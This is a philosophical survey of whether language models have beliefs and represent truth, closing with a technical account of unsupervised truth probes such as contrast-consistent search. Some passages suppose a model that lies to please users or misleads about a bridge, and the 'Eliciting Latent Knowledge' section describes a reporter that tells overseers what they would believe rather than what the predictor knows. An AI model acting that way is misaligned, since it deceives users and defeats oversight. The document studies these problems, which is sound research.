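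They also describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) in which a network's method changed while its task stayed the same. The researchers trained the network to add numbers that wrap around, as the hours do on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new sums, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too. It had learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there.

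This reply shows only that a model trained on prediction could track the truth. Whether it does depends partly on how much tracking the truth improves its predictions. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that the most probable words and the true ones often differ. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears more often in large collections of text than the correct claim, so a good predictor will sometimes repeat the myth.

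A good predictor has to continue a neurology textbook and a self-help book differently. Information about how brains work and which writers get it wrong would help. But information about what each kind of writer tends to say might be enough, even if the predictor doesn't mark either writer's claims as true.

The second claim is also too simple a description of most current chatbots. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha is answering, notes that training after the prediction stage often rewards true answers, though imperfectly.

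### Views on which behaviour decides

The lists above set conditions on what happens inside a system. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think belief requires no particular kind of internal state. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. This fits ordinary practice, since people understood each other's beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain.

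Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion more directly. They argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

Even if behaviour can be enough to establish belief, a high factuality score alone doesn't prove it on an interpretationist view, because beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. We therefore can't work out a system's beliefs from its actions without also working out what it wants.

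Suppose a model answers that bridge 17 is closed. It may believe this and want to inform us. It may believe that the bridge is open and want to keep us away. Or it may have no belief about the bridge and want only to give the answer a grader expects. A factuality benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations, because it lets the model act only by answering questions and is built on the assumption that the model wants to inform us.

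### What a broader behavioural test would include

A behavioural test of belief would need tasks in which the same belief leads to different actions. Testers could ask a system to send an ambulance to the hospital, schedule repairs and warn lorry drivers. They could then change its goal, for example by running a simulation in which it plays a saboteur who wants to delay the ambulance. If the system believes that bridge 17 is closed, it should send the ambulance by another route when trying to help and direct it to the bridge when playing the saboteur. If a single list of open and closed bridges predicted the system's choices across hundreds of such tasks, an interpretationist would have good reason to say it believed what was on the list.

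These actions could all consist of writing text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the second role, ChatGPT-3 made higher offers in the first. This suggests that its earlier experience affected its strategy, but it does not show that the model has a stable set of beliefs.

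The test would also need to give the system new evidence. If a message reports that bridge 17 has reopened, the system should change every plan that depended on the closure. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong counter-evidence. A trained model's weights stay fixed, which seems to suggest that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations change as it reads new information, so it can revise its beliefs for the rest of a conversation.

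Testers would have to repeat all this with different prompts, because small changes in wording can alter how a model behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes lies to achieve it. The second reply preserves the claim that models have beliefs, but it would make a model's benchmark answers weaker evidence of what it believes.

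Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, come closer to what interpretationists look for. They break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set their goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than coherent desires. Systems that keep notes between sessions partly avoid the memory problem. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open but expect it to be easier to settle for people who require internal representations, because researchers can examine all of a model's activations.

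A familiar objection to judging by behaviour alone whether a system has beliefs is that a giant lookup table could pass any test, because it would contain a suitable reply to every possible conversation without ever working anything out. Interpretationists can accept that such a table would have beliefs, or they can point out that nobody could build it. The table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, to give a route for every combination of 100 open or closed bridges. A system of realistic size that passed the test would have to work out its routes from information about individual bridges. In practice, then, passing a broad enough behavioural test would also be evidence about what happens inside the system.

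### Inferentialism

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that meaning is based on a statement's role in reasoning rather than on representation. On this view, called inferentialism, a statement gets its meaning from what entitles someone to make it and what follows from it. For example, "Bridge 17 is closed" means what it does partly because it implies that cars cannot cross and that an ambulance needs another route.

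*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's inferentialism to language models. Brandom accepts that words refer to things, but he explains reference through inference. For example, we can see that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus because replacing one name with the other keeps a good inference good. He treats "true" as similar to a pronoun, because someone who says "That's true" is referring back to an earlier statement.

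Arai and Tsugawa think that models fit this picture because they learn inferences directly from how people use words. A model can go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without anyone giving it the rule that all apples are fruits. They reject explaining what a model's statements mean by their truth conditions, because they think that truth for a model is relative to its training text. This reasoning seems hasty, since a historian who learned everything she knows about ancient Rome from books would still make claims that are true or false because of what happened there.

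If inferentialists are right, a model's statements might have meaning even if we could find nothing in the model that stood for a bridge. But critics object that inferentialism "loses the world". The novelist's reports support the same kinds of inference as accurate ones, so inferences among statements do not seem enough to connect "bridge 17" with an actual bridge. Brandom replies by distinguishing what a community takes to be correct from what is correct. In later work, he adds that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us.

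Brandom's own version also gives perception a role in meaning, so that seeing a lowered barrier can entitle someone to say that the bridge is closed. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model trained only on text may fit a more extreme version that leaves perception out. They do not consider this a problem for their analysis, since models that process images could fit Brandom's version. But leaving perception out matters a good deal for factuality, because perception connects reasoning about a bridge to the bridge itself.

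Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from Brandom. To make a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and she must bear the consequences of losing her entitlement to what she said. An inspector who files a false report, for example, may lose her job. Fenoglio calls this requirement "positional" and holds that no behavioural evidence or benchmark could show that a model meets it, however capable the model is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

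This directly opposes interpretationism, but it is more about responsibility for statements than about representation. An animal that finds its way home probably represents its surroundings, even though it makes no statements to be responsible for.

### Whether models lack propositions

Mácha argues that current models lack what they would need in order to represent truth at all. They represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only a whole proposition, such as that the capital of France is Paris, can be true or false. He describes a proposition as a separate unit that a system can combine with others, and gives it three features:

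- It has a truth value, or a probability of being true.
- The system can find and change it independently of other propositions.
- Training, design or added knowledge links it to a state of affairs that someone can check, or to a reliable substitute such as a curated database.

Mácha's main evidence comes from attempts to correct individual errors. In one study, researchers edited a model to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia. The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that models don't store each fact in a separate place, so changing one can disturb others.

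This is good evidence that the edited model did not keep its facts in separate units, but weaker evidence that it did not represent them. Mácha himself accepts that models represent simple propositions, with each one spread over many vectors (lists of numbers). Neither Harding nor Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to be in one place or independent of all others. People's beliefs may not be independent either, since we often revise several when we change our minds about one.

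Mácha also argues that the best explanation for models' false statements, which he calls hallucinations, is that the models cannot represent truth. But he claims only that representing truth is necessary for avoiding hallucinations. A model could therefore represent truth and still hallucinate, so its hallucinations do not show that it lacks this ability.

Mácha also uses hallucinations to argue against the interpretationists. Davidson's interpreter has to find most of a speaker's beliefs true, and Mácha thinks models make too many false and inconsistent statements for that. Chalmers replies that people are often wrong too, and that models consistently answer correctly on many subjects.

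Low benchmark scores do little to support Mácha here, because SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric exclude questions that models found easy. Davidson's interpreter would start with easy questions, such as whether cars can drive over bridges.

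## Whether the content is about the world or about text

Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that separates true statements about bridges from false ones, and changing that state changes the model's answers as predicted. The state then carries information about the bridges that the model uses. But the state could represent either the bridges themselves or what people write and believe about them, since the two usually vary together.

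### Four rival contents

When the model reads "Bridge 17 is open", the state could register any of the following:

- Bridge 17 is open.
- The reports in the training text say that bridge 17 is open.
- A typical writer would say that bridge 17 is open.
- Human raters would approve of the answer "open".

Which of these contents the state has determines when it is mistaken. If the bridge closed last night and nobody has reported it, a state that still registers "true" is wrong if it is about the bridge and right if it has any of the other three contents.

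| Situation | Is the bridge open? | Do the reports say so? | Would a typical writer say so? | Would raters approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, as everyone knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed last night, with no report yet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports say closed; most writers have missed this, but raters check the reports | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reports say closed; writers and raters have both missed this | No | No | Yes | Yes |

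The last three rows are enough to distinguish every pair of contents. Ordinary test items resemble the first row because, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, researchers can test only settled claims. For these, reliable sources have usually published the answer, typical writers repeat it, and raters can look it up. The false items tend to be statements such as "Paris is in Germany", which are untrue and which reliable sources, typical writers and raters would all reject.

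Adding more items of this kind doesn't help. Suppose the state matches the truth on 1,000 ordinary items. That result is equally probable whether the state registers the facts or what the reports say about them, so it doesn't change the odds between the two contents.

The list of rivals is probably incomplete too. In a blog post about their paper on grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept, because its training was so unlike a human life. A state might register some mixture of truth, familiarity and good style that we have no word for.

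### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have long argued about a simpler case, which is what certain cells in a frog's retina represent. These cells fire when something small and dark moves across the frog's field of view, and the frog strikes with its tongue. In the frog's pond, such things are nearly always flies, but the frog will also strike at a pellet. The cells might represent flies, food or small moving specks.

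Feeding a frog pellets can show whether it responds to specks that aren't flies, but not what its cells represent. A frog that strikes at a pellet may have mistaken it for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a speck. The same problem arises for a language model whose internal state matches reports about bridges even when the reports are wrong. The state may be about the reports, or it may be about the bridges and mistaken. Deciding between these interpretations requires an account of what the state is supposed to do.

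Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, aim to explain in naturalistic terms how mental states can be about things (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). They appeal to functions, which a state can acquire through natural selection or learning. Frogs that struck at small dark things survived because those things fed them, so on this view a strike at an inedible pellet is an error. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes this example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea and leaves open whether the frog's target is flies or anything nutritious.

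Some versions of teleosemantics explain a signal's content by how its receiver responds. In an example from *Teleosemantics*, monkeys run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The first call is true if there is a leopard nearby, because that is when running up a tree helps a monkey survive.

In a language model, the later layers are the receivers of a state, and they respond by making some tokens more probable and others less. It is less clear whether raising the probability of "open" is the appropriate response when the bridge is open, when "open" is the next word in the text, or when a rater will like the answer.

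### A reporter that predicts what people would conclude

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, face a practical version of this problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would still look good, but the predictor may have internal states that represent the theft, since it had to work out what would happen to forecast the video.

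To get at this information, the developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal states. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds the state that registers whether the diamond is there and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

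The two give the same answer in every training case, because the developers included only cases that people could judge correctly. Their answers differ for the thief's picture, where the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

With more cameras or a more careful examination of the video, people can label harder cases, which rule out a simulator of a less careful observer. A simulator of the more careful observer would still pass. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that simulating a person takes more work than reading off the predictor's state. But if the predictor's states correspond poorly to human concepts such as "diamond", translating them could take more work than simulating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and for each proposal they could describe a situation in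 which it failed.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that a predictor knows where a diamond is and considers how to train a reporter to reveal what the predictor knows. With language models, it is also disputed whether they have such knowledge at all. A probe, like the reporter, can learn to predict what people would judge true instead of what is true, because researchers train it on statements that people have already labeled true or false.

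### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways with the kind of reply the other used to send. When the castaway writes about coconuts, the octopus replies suitably, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

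Bender and Koller drew two conclusions from their octopus thought experiment that need different evidence. One was a prediction that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Good answers to such questions are evidence against this prediction, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible ones. Their version of the story therefore supposes that the castaways never notice that the octopus is answering.

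The other conclusion was that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, however good they are. In the version where nobody notices the switch, no reply could count against this, but evidence about the octopus's internal states might. Suppose it used the messages to keep a running count of the coconuts left on each island, and used the count to reply. Many people would then find it harder to insist that none of its states was about coconuts. This would not persuade someone who thinks a state can be about coconuts only if the octopus has experienced them directly.

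The octopus has some link to coconuts, because the castaways' messages vary with what is on the islands, and so its replies depend on the truth through other people. The argument has to be that this is the wrong kind of link.

A language model's connection to the world is indirect, but so is perception, so indirectness alone does not prevent the model's content from being about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people can think and talk about only because they learned of it from others. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) takes a similar view. Arai and Tsugawa object that the people who supply a model's text and ratings can easily distort what reaches it. This is a good reason to check a model's answers, but textbooks can also mislead people, whose thoughts are still about the world.

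How people use words gives a better reason for doubt. Williams notes that we often use a word when the thing it names is absent, past, future or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a much worse sign of a nearby coconut than smoke is of fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves acknowledge that people, unlike models, have some direct experience to connect with what they learn from others.

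### Causes and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a causal link is not enough, since a representation must also be able to be wrong. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

1. The state stands in a suitable causal or informational relation to the thing.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

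Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text provides the first, because people who perceive and act in the world produce it. For the second, they look at training. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and by that standard a false but common continuation is a success. But a model can acquire a further function that it fulfils by producing tokens. Developers who train a model on human ratings typically ask the raters to reward truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that success then depends on how the world is, so internal states that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry. If the trained model answers that a closed bridge is open, it fails at this further function.

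A representation can be about the world even if it is often wrong. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm states are still about predators.

More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only on lists of board game moves has to predict the next legal move, and keeping track of the board may be the best way to do that. A prompt with a few worked examples may also set a temporary standard of success that depends on the world.

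On this account, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would receive far more information about the world than a language model does, but would still only predict recordings that other beings had produced. They doubt that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, represents the things in the images, because they see nothing in its training that would give it a function whose success depends on how the world is. They also argue that connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing if the robot's successes and failures never change the model.

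Evidence about training could count against their view of a particular model. Researchers could track the model's internal states through fine-tuning, the stage of training after pre-training. If states that carried information about the bridges survived equally often whether or not they made the model's answers more accurate, the model would not meet the second condition. A wrong answer would not count against their view, because they can classify it as a misrepresentation.

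### Whether ratings select for truth or for approval

Their critics mostly accept this history but describe it differently. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, also starts from teleosemantics but concludes that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together. On its account, fine-tuning then shifts what these states represent towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

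The question about the frog can be adapted to compare these descriptions. A frog that caught only things that looked like flies but contained no food would starve, so the food mattered. Now suppose a rater wrongly believes that bridge 17 is open. Training rewards the model for answering "open" and penalises it for answering "closed". The rater's approval seems to matter here as food matters to the frog, and truth matters only through its effect on approval.

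How much truth and expected approval diverge depends on the mistakes raters make. Suppose raters judge 100 statements and are wrong about 10. A model that always states the truth wins approval for 90 answers, while one that always states what the raters believe wins it for all 100. Training favours the second model if it can predict the mistakes, as it may well be able to when they are popular myths. If the mistakes are random slips, a model can't predict them, so stating the truth earns the most approval it can expect throughout training, despite the occasional penalty.

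Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on ratings can give a model tasks that involve tracking the truth. Raters mark answers down for being false, so falsity is part of what causes the change in the model. One could reply that the cause is the rater's belief that the answer is false. Both descriptions seem accurate, because the truth affects the belief, the belief affects the rating, and the rating affects the model. We still have to decide which link in this chain the model's states are about, and examining the chain more closely may not settle that.

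Even if training rewards a model for matching people's beliefs, its states need not be about those beliefs. A teacher marks answers about the Battle of Hastings according to what the teacher believes, but the pupil ends up with beliefs about the battle rather than the teacher. However, pupils also have other sources and know that teachers can be wrong. A model that had learned to give each rater their preferred answer would be more like a pupil who had learned only which answers the teacher prefers.

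The conclusion about human beliefs also seems weakest where a program grades the answers, for example by running a model's code or checking its proofs. Success then depends on whether the code works or the proof is valid, whatever anyone believes.

Evidence against *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* would be a state that followed the facts when common wording and the raters' beliefs both contradicted them. A state that followed the raters' mistakes would fit the paper's conclusion, but Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the state was still about the bridges, only mistaken.

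The paper also argues that a system can be competent at dealing with the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's success on a task that requires understanding would not by itself show that its states are about the world.

### A map of Earth on Mars

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues that teleosemantics should not extend to language models. Philosophers developed it for animals such as frogs. In their case, selection comes from the world itself, the standard of success comes from the animal's own needs, and the result is an ability to cope with its surroundings. For a language model, selection works through text, the standard comes from human raters, and the result is an ability to produce suitable language. The model's connection to the world derives from that of the raters.

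Cojocariu also objects that a model's dependence on the world is only inherited. The frog's cells stop responding if the fly disappears, but a language model's states for the word "fire" would stay the same if every fire in the world went out.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes. "Outside" comes to mean a place where people die without a suit, and "heavy" shifts in meaning because gravity is weaker. The model still generates advice to step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth, accurate in its structure but connected to nothing where the settlers live.

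The example shows that the model's answers don't change with its surroundings, but I'm not convinced that it shows more. A map of Earth is no use for finding your way on Mars, but it is still a map of Earth. Similarly, the model's states could be about air and gravity on Earth even though its advice is deadly on Mars. A friend on Earth who had forgotten where the settlers were might write to them with the same advice. If someone told the model in the prompt that it was on Mars, it would probably change its answer, though Cojocariu could reply that this too is only a response to text.

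Cojocariu also compares models to pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape and colours but, in Cojocariu's view, does not refer to the cat. An invented image could look exactly the same with no cat involved. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks resemblance is enough for reference, but Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject that view.

Cojocariu holds that a language-based evaluation cannot distinguish a connection to the world from a sufficiently good command of language, so no answer a model gave could count against his position. He thinks the connection comes from an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it, as when a cat tracks a mouse. In his view, adding a camera to a model that learns from large batches of recorded data would not provide that connection.

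In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems for which the contrast with animals is less sharp. Recent models for controlling robots train on images, language and records of movement. At least some of their internal states persist because they help a robot choose actions that bring about a result in the world, so the world has a larger part in selecting these states than in selecting a chatbot's. But the robots have no needs of their own, so they probably wouldn't meet Cojocariu's requirements.

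### When a matching structure counts

Another approach starts from the arrangement of a model's states. Two structures correspond if we can pair their parts so that the relations among parts in one match those in the other. For example, neighbouring stations on a city map stand for neighbouring stations on the line. Rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places are more strongly connected to each other. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal.

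Goldstein and Levinstein include a theory of this kind among those on which they find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Williams thinks that a correspondence on its own proves little, because correspondences are everywhere. Distances between points in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. He therefore sets two further conditions:

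- The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations.
- The system's success at its tasks must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2024) as evidence on the first condition. They extracted the change that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and added it while the model was processing other countries. The change produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". It had no effect in 37% of cases, so it was only part of how the model found capitals. But the result suggests that the model's processing can use a relation between states.

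The second condition is harder to test, because text about the world has a structure similar to the world's. If a model's states for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves, the model may be relying on that match, or on a match with how people use colour words, which has a similar structure.

Success also depends on the task. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides between these tasks by looking at which outcomes shaped the model during training. A model that is only pre-trained has the task of predicting text, while one fine-tuned on ratings can also have the task of answering truthfully.

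A model whose task is to predict text could still do so by representing the world. For example, to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. It might instead predict the next words directly from the earlier ones, without representing the capitals.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's states represent the world or text. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust the model's states to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the common word pairings. Whichever adjustment improves performance more is likely to involve the structure the model relies on. Performance has to mean predicting text for a pre-trained model and answering truthfully for one with the right kind of fine-tuning.

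An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They pushed two models' states for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' real positions, and the models became worse at naming the right countries. Williams has two reservations. The models had only been pre-trained, so by his standard Chen and colleagues should have measured how well the models predicted text. They also did not compare the effect with that of disturbing a match between the models' states and word statistics.

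This gives Williams's account a clearer test than most rival accounts have. If adjusting the states to match word statistics helped consistently, while adjusting them to match the world did not, he would have to say that the states in that model were about text. That result would not refute his general theory, which allows for it. The result could also differ from one subject to another, so a model might represent the positions of cities but only the wording of reports about bridges.

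### What a model represents for its users

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science, where a "model" is something like a map or a set of equations that people use to learn about something else. He distinguishes three views of what such a model represents: whatever it resembles, whatever its users intend it to represent, or whatever the norms for using it specify.

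Accounts of what makes a map represent a particular city treat mistakes differently. If the map must resemble the city, a very bad map of Lisbon may not count as a map of Lisbon. If users' intentions decide, someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon has turned it into a map of Brussels, which seems wrong. If norms decide, she is misusing a map of Lisbon, and a map can be inaccurate but still be a map of its city.

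Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions and do not directly represent the world. The models' makers define this class by choosing the text and training. Users mostly generate imaginary members of the class, so on this account chatting with a model is taking part in a fiction. The text can still have real effects once people adopt it as their own.

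Ruyant's conclusion is separate from the question of what a model's internal states represent. A weather map represents the weather for the people who read it, whether or not the paper has states that represent anything. So the conclusion could be true of a model whose internal states were about bridges, and false of one whose states were only about words.

If norms determine what a model represents, the relevant evidence is how people use it. Suppose a roads authority adopted a language model as its official record of which bridges were open, with rules for correcting it and for acting on its answers. On a norm-based view, that model would seem to represent the bridges, even if it often got them wrong. Developers who publish factuality scores already encourage people to treat a model's answers as information about the world, so it is less clear that current models represent only appropriate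 language.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

A model's words might be about the world even if its internal states are not. In the 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person originally given the name. A person can refer to a historical figure after overhearing the name once, even if everything else she believes about him is false.

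Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that even if a model is trained only on strings of text, its words may refer to things in the world because the strings have histories that connect them to those things. Ants whose tracks in the sand happened to spell "Bridge 17" would not have referred to any bridge, because the tracks would have no such history. The philosopher Steffen Koch has also argued from Kripke's theory that language models' words can refer.

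On this view, even the octopus's signal for "coconut" could refer to coconuts, because the octopus learned the signal from people who used it for coconuts. Bender and Koller could still be right that the octopus doesn't understand what it is sending.

It is less clear what a speaker must do to join such a chain. Kripke thought she must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. If joining the chain requires a real intention, evidence that models lack such intentions would count against the claim that their words refer. If it requires only consistently using the name as others do, the claim would be weakened if a model used "Bridge 17" in a way that fitted some other bridge, or none.

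A benchmark can score a model's answers as true or false even if their words refer to things only because of how people use them. The answer "Bridge 17 is open" is false if the bridge is closed, but its being false does not show that anything inside the model represents the bridge. If a clerk who knows no English copied the sentence onto a sign, drivers could rightly complain that the sign was wrong, even though the clerk had no belief about the bridge.

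## Looking for truth in a model's internal activity

Since about 2022, researchers have tried to tell from a model's activations, rather than its answers, whether the model registers a statement as true. If this worked, they could tell what the model registers about bridge 17 even when its answer repeats a common mistake or is only what the user wants to hear. The activations for one token can be treated as a point in a space with perhaps several thousand dimensions. Researchers usually look for a truth direction, which is a direction in this space along which true and false statements separate.

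### Contrast-consistent search

Labels can pass people's mistakes on to a probe, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they reasoned that few other features of a text share this logical structure. CCS looks for a direction that has it.

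The researchers start with a set of yes-or-no questions. They turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which we can call x⁺ and x⁻. They run the model on both and record the activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The two texts differ in their last word and in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers compute the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtract them:

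φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A probe then converts these activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

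The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the other term makes the probe more confident by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its loss on that question is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The answer counts as "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5, and here it is 0.85.

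The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the correct answers at this step, and no reported accuracy could fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose the right end without the correct answers, using statements joined by "and".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for truth in a model's internal activity without using labels. It used six models, all from 2021 or earlier, and ten sets of questions, including whether a film review was positive and whether a passage supported answering "yes" to a question. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on some of the test material. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for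 a probe trained on labels. In another test, questions with wrong answers came before the real question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to have kept the right answers internally while giving more wrong ones.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS's loss cannot explain these results. Their first theorem concerns any function h(q) that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answers are exactly h.

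We can check this with two questions, "Is bridge 17 open?" and "Is bridge 18 open?". Suppose bridge 17 is open and bridge 18 is closed. One probe correctly labels the first question "yes" and the second "no". Another probe labels each question by coin toss, with heads for "yes", and gets heads both times, so it labels both questions "yes".

| Labelling and question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
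|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, bridge 17 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Truth, bridge 18 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
| Coin, bridge 17 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Coin, bridge 18 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |

Both probes have the lowest possible loss, although the coin's label for bridge 18 is wrong. Swapping "yes" and "no" would correct that label but make the one for bridge 17 wrong.

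Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved another theorem to cover them. Suppose we want the probe that gave 0.9 and 0.2 to answer "no". We replace each probability p with 1 − p, which gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula arbitrarily gives low probabilities a smaller loss. If we change the formula so that high and low probabilities count equally, the total loss stays the same. We can therefore convert any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss.

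These theorems concern which probes would have a low loss, not which ones training will find. A linear probe can only use differences that lie along some direction in the activations, and a model may have no direction that matches a set of coin tosses. Even a probe that fitted the tosses for its training questions could not predict them for new ones. The CCS probes were right on about 71% of questions they had not been trained on, so they had found something related to the right answers.

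Farquhar and colleagues argue that what a probe finds depends on the most prominent feature of the activations, which can vary with the prompt, the model and the training procedure. That feature might be truth, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same hidden assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", and CCS then works only if the next most prominent feature is the model's knowledge.

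Results from a simpler method support this explanation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without considering logical consistency. Scott Emmons pointed out that in the original CCS experiments, PCA on the differences within each pair was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to have come from pairing opposite answers.

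### Bananas, sheds and Alice

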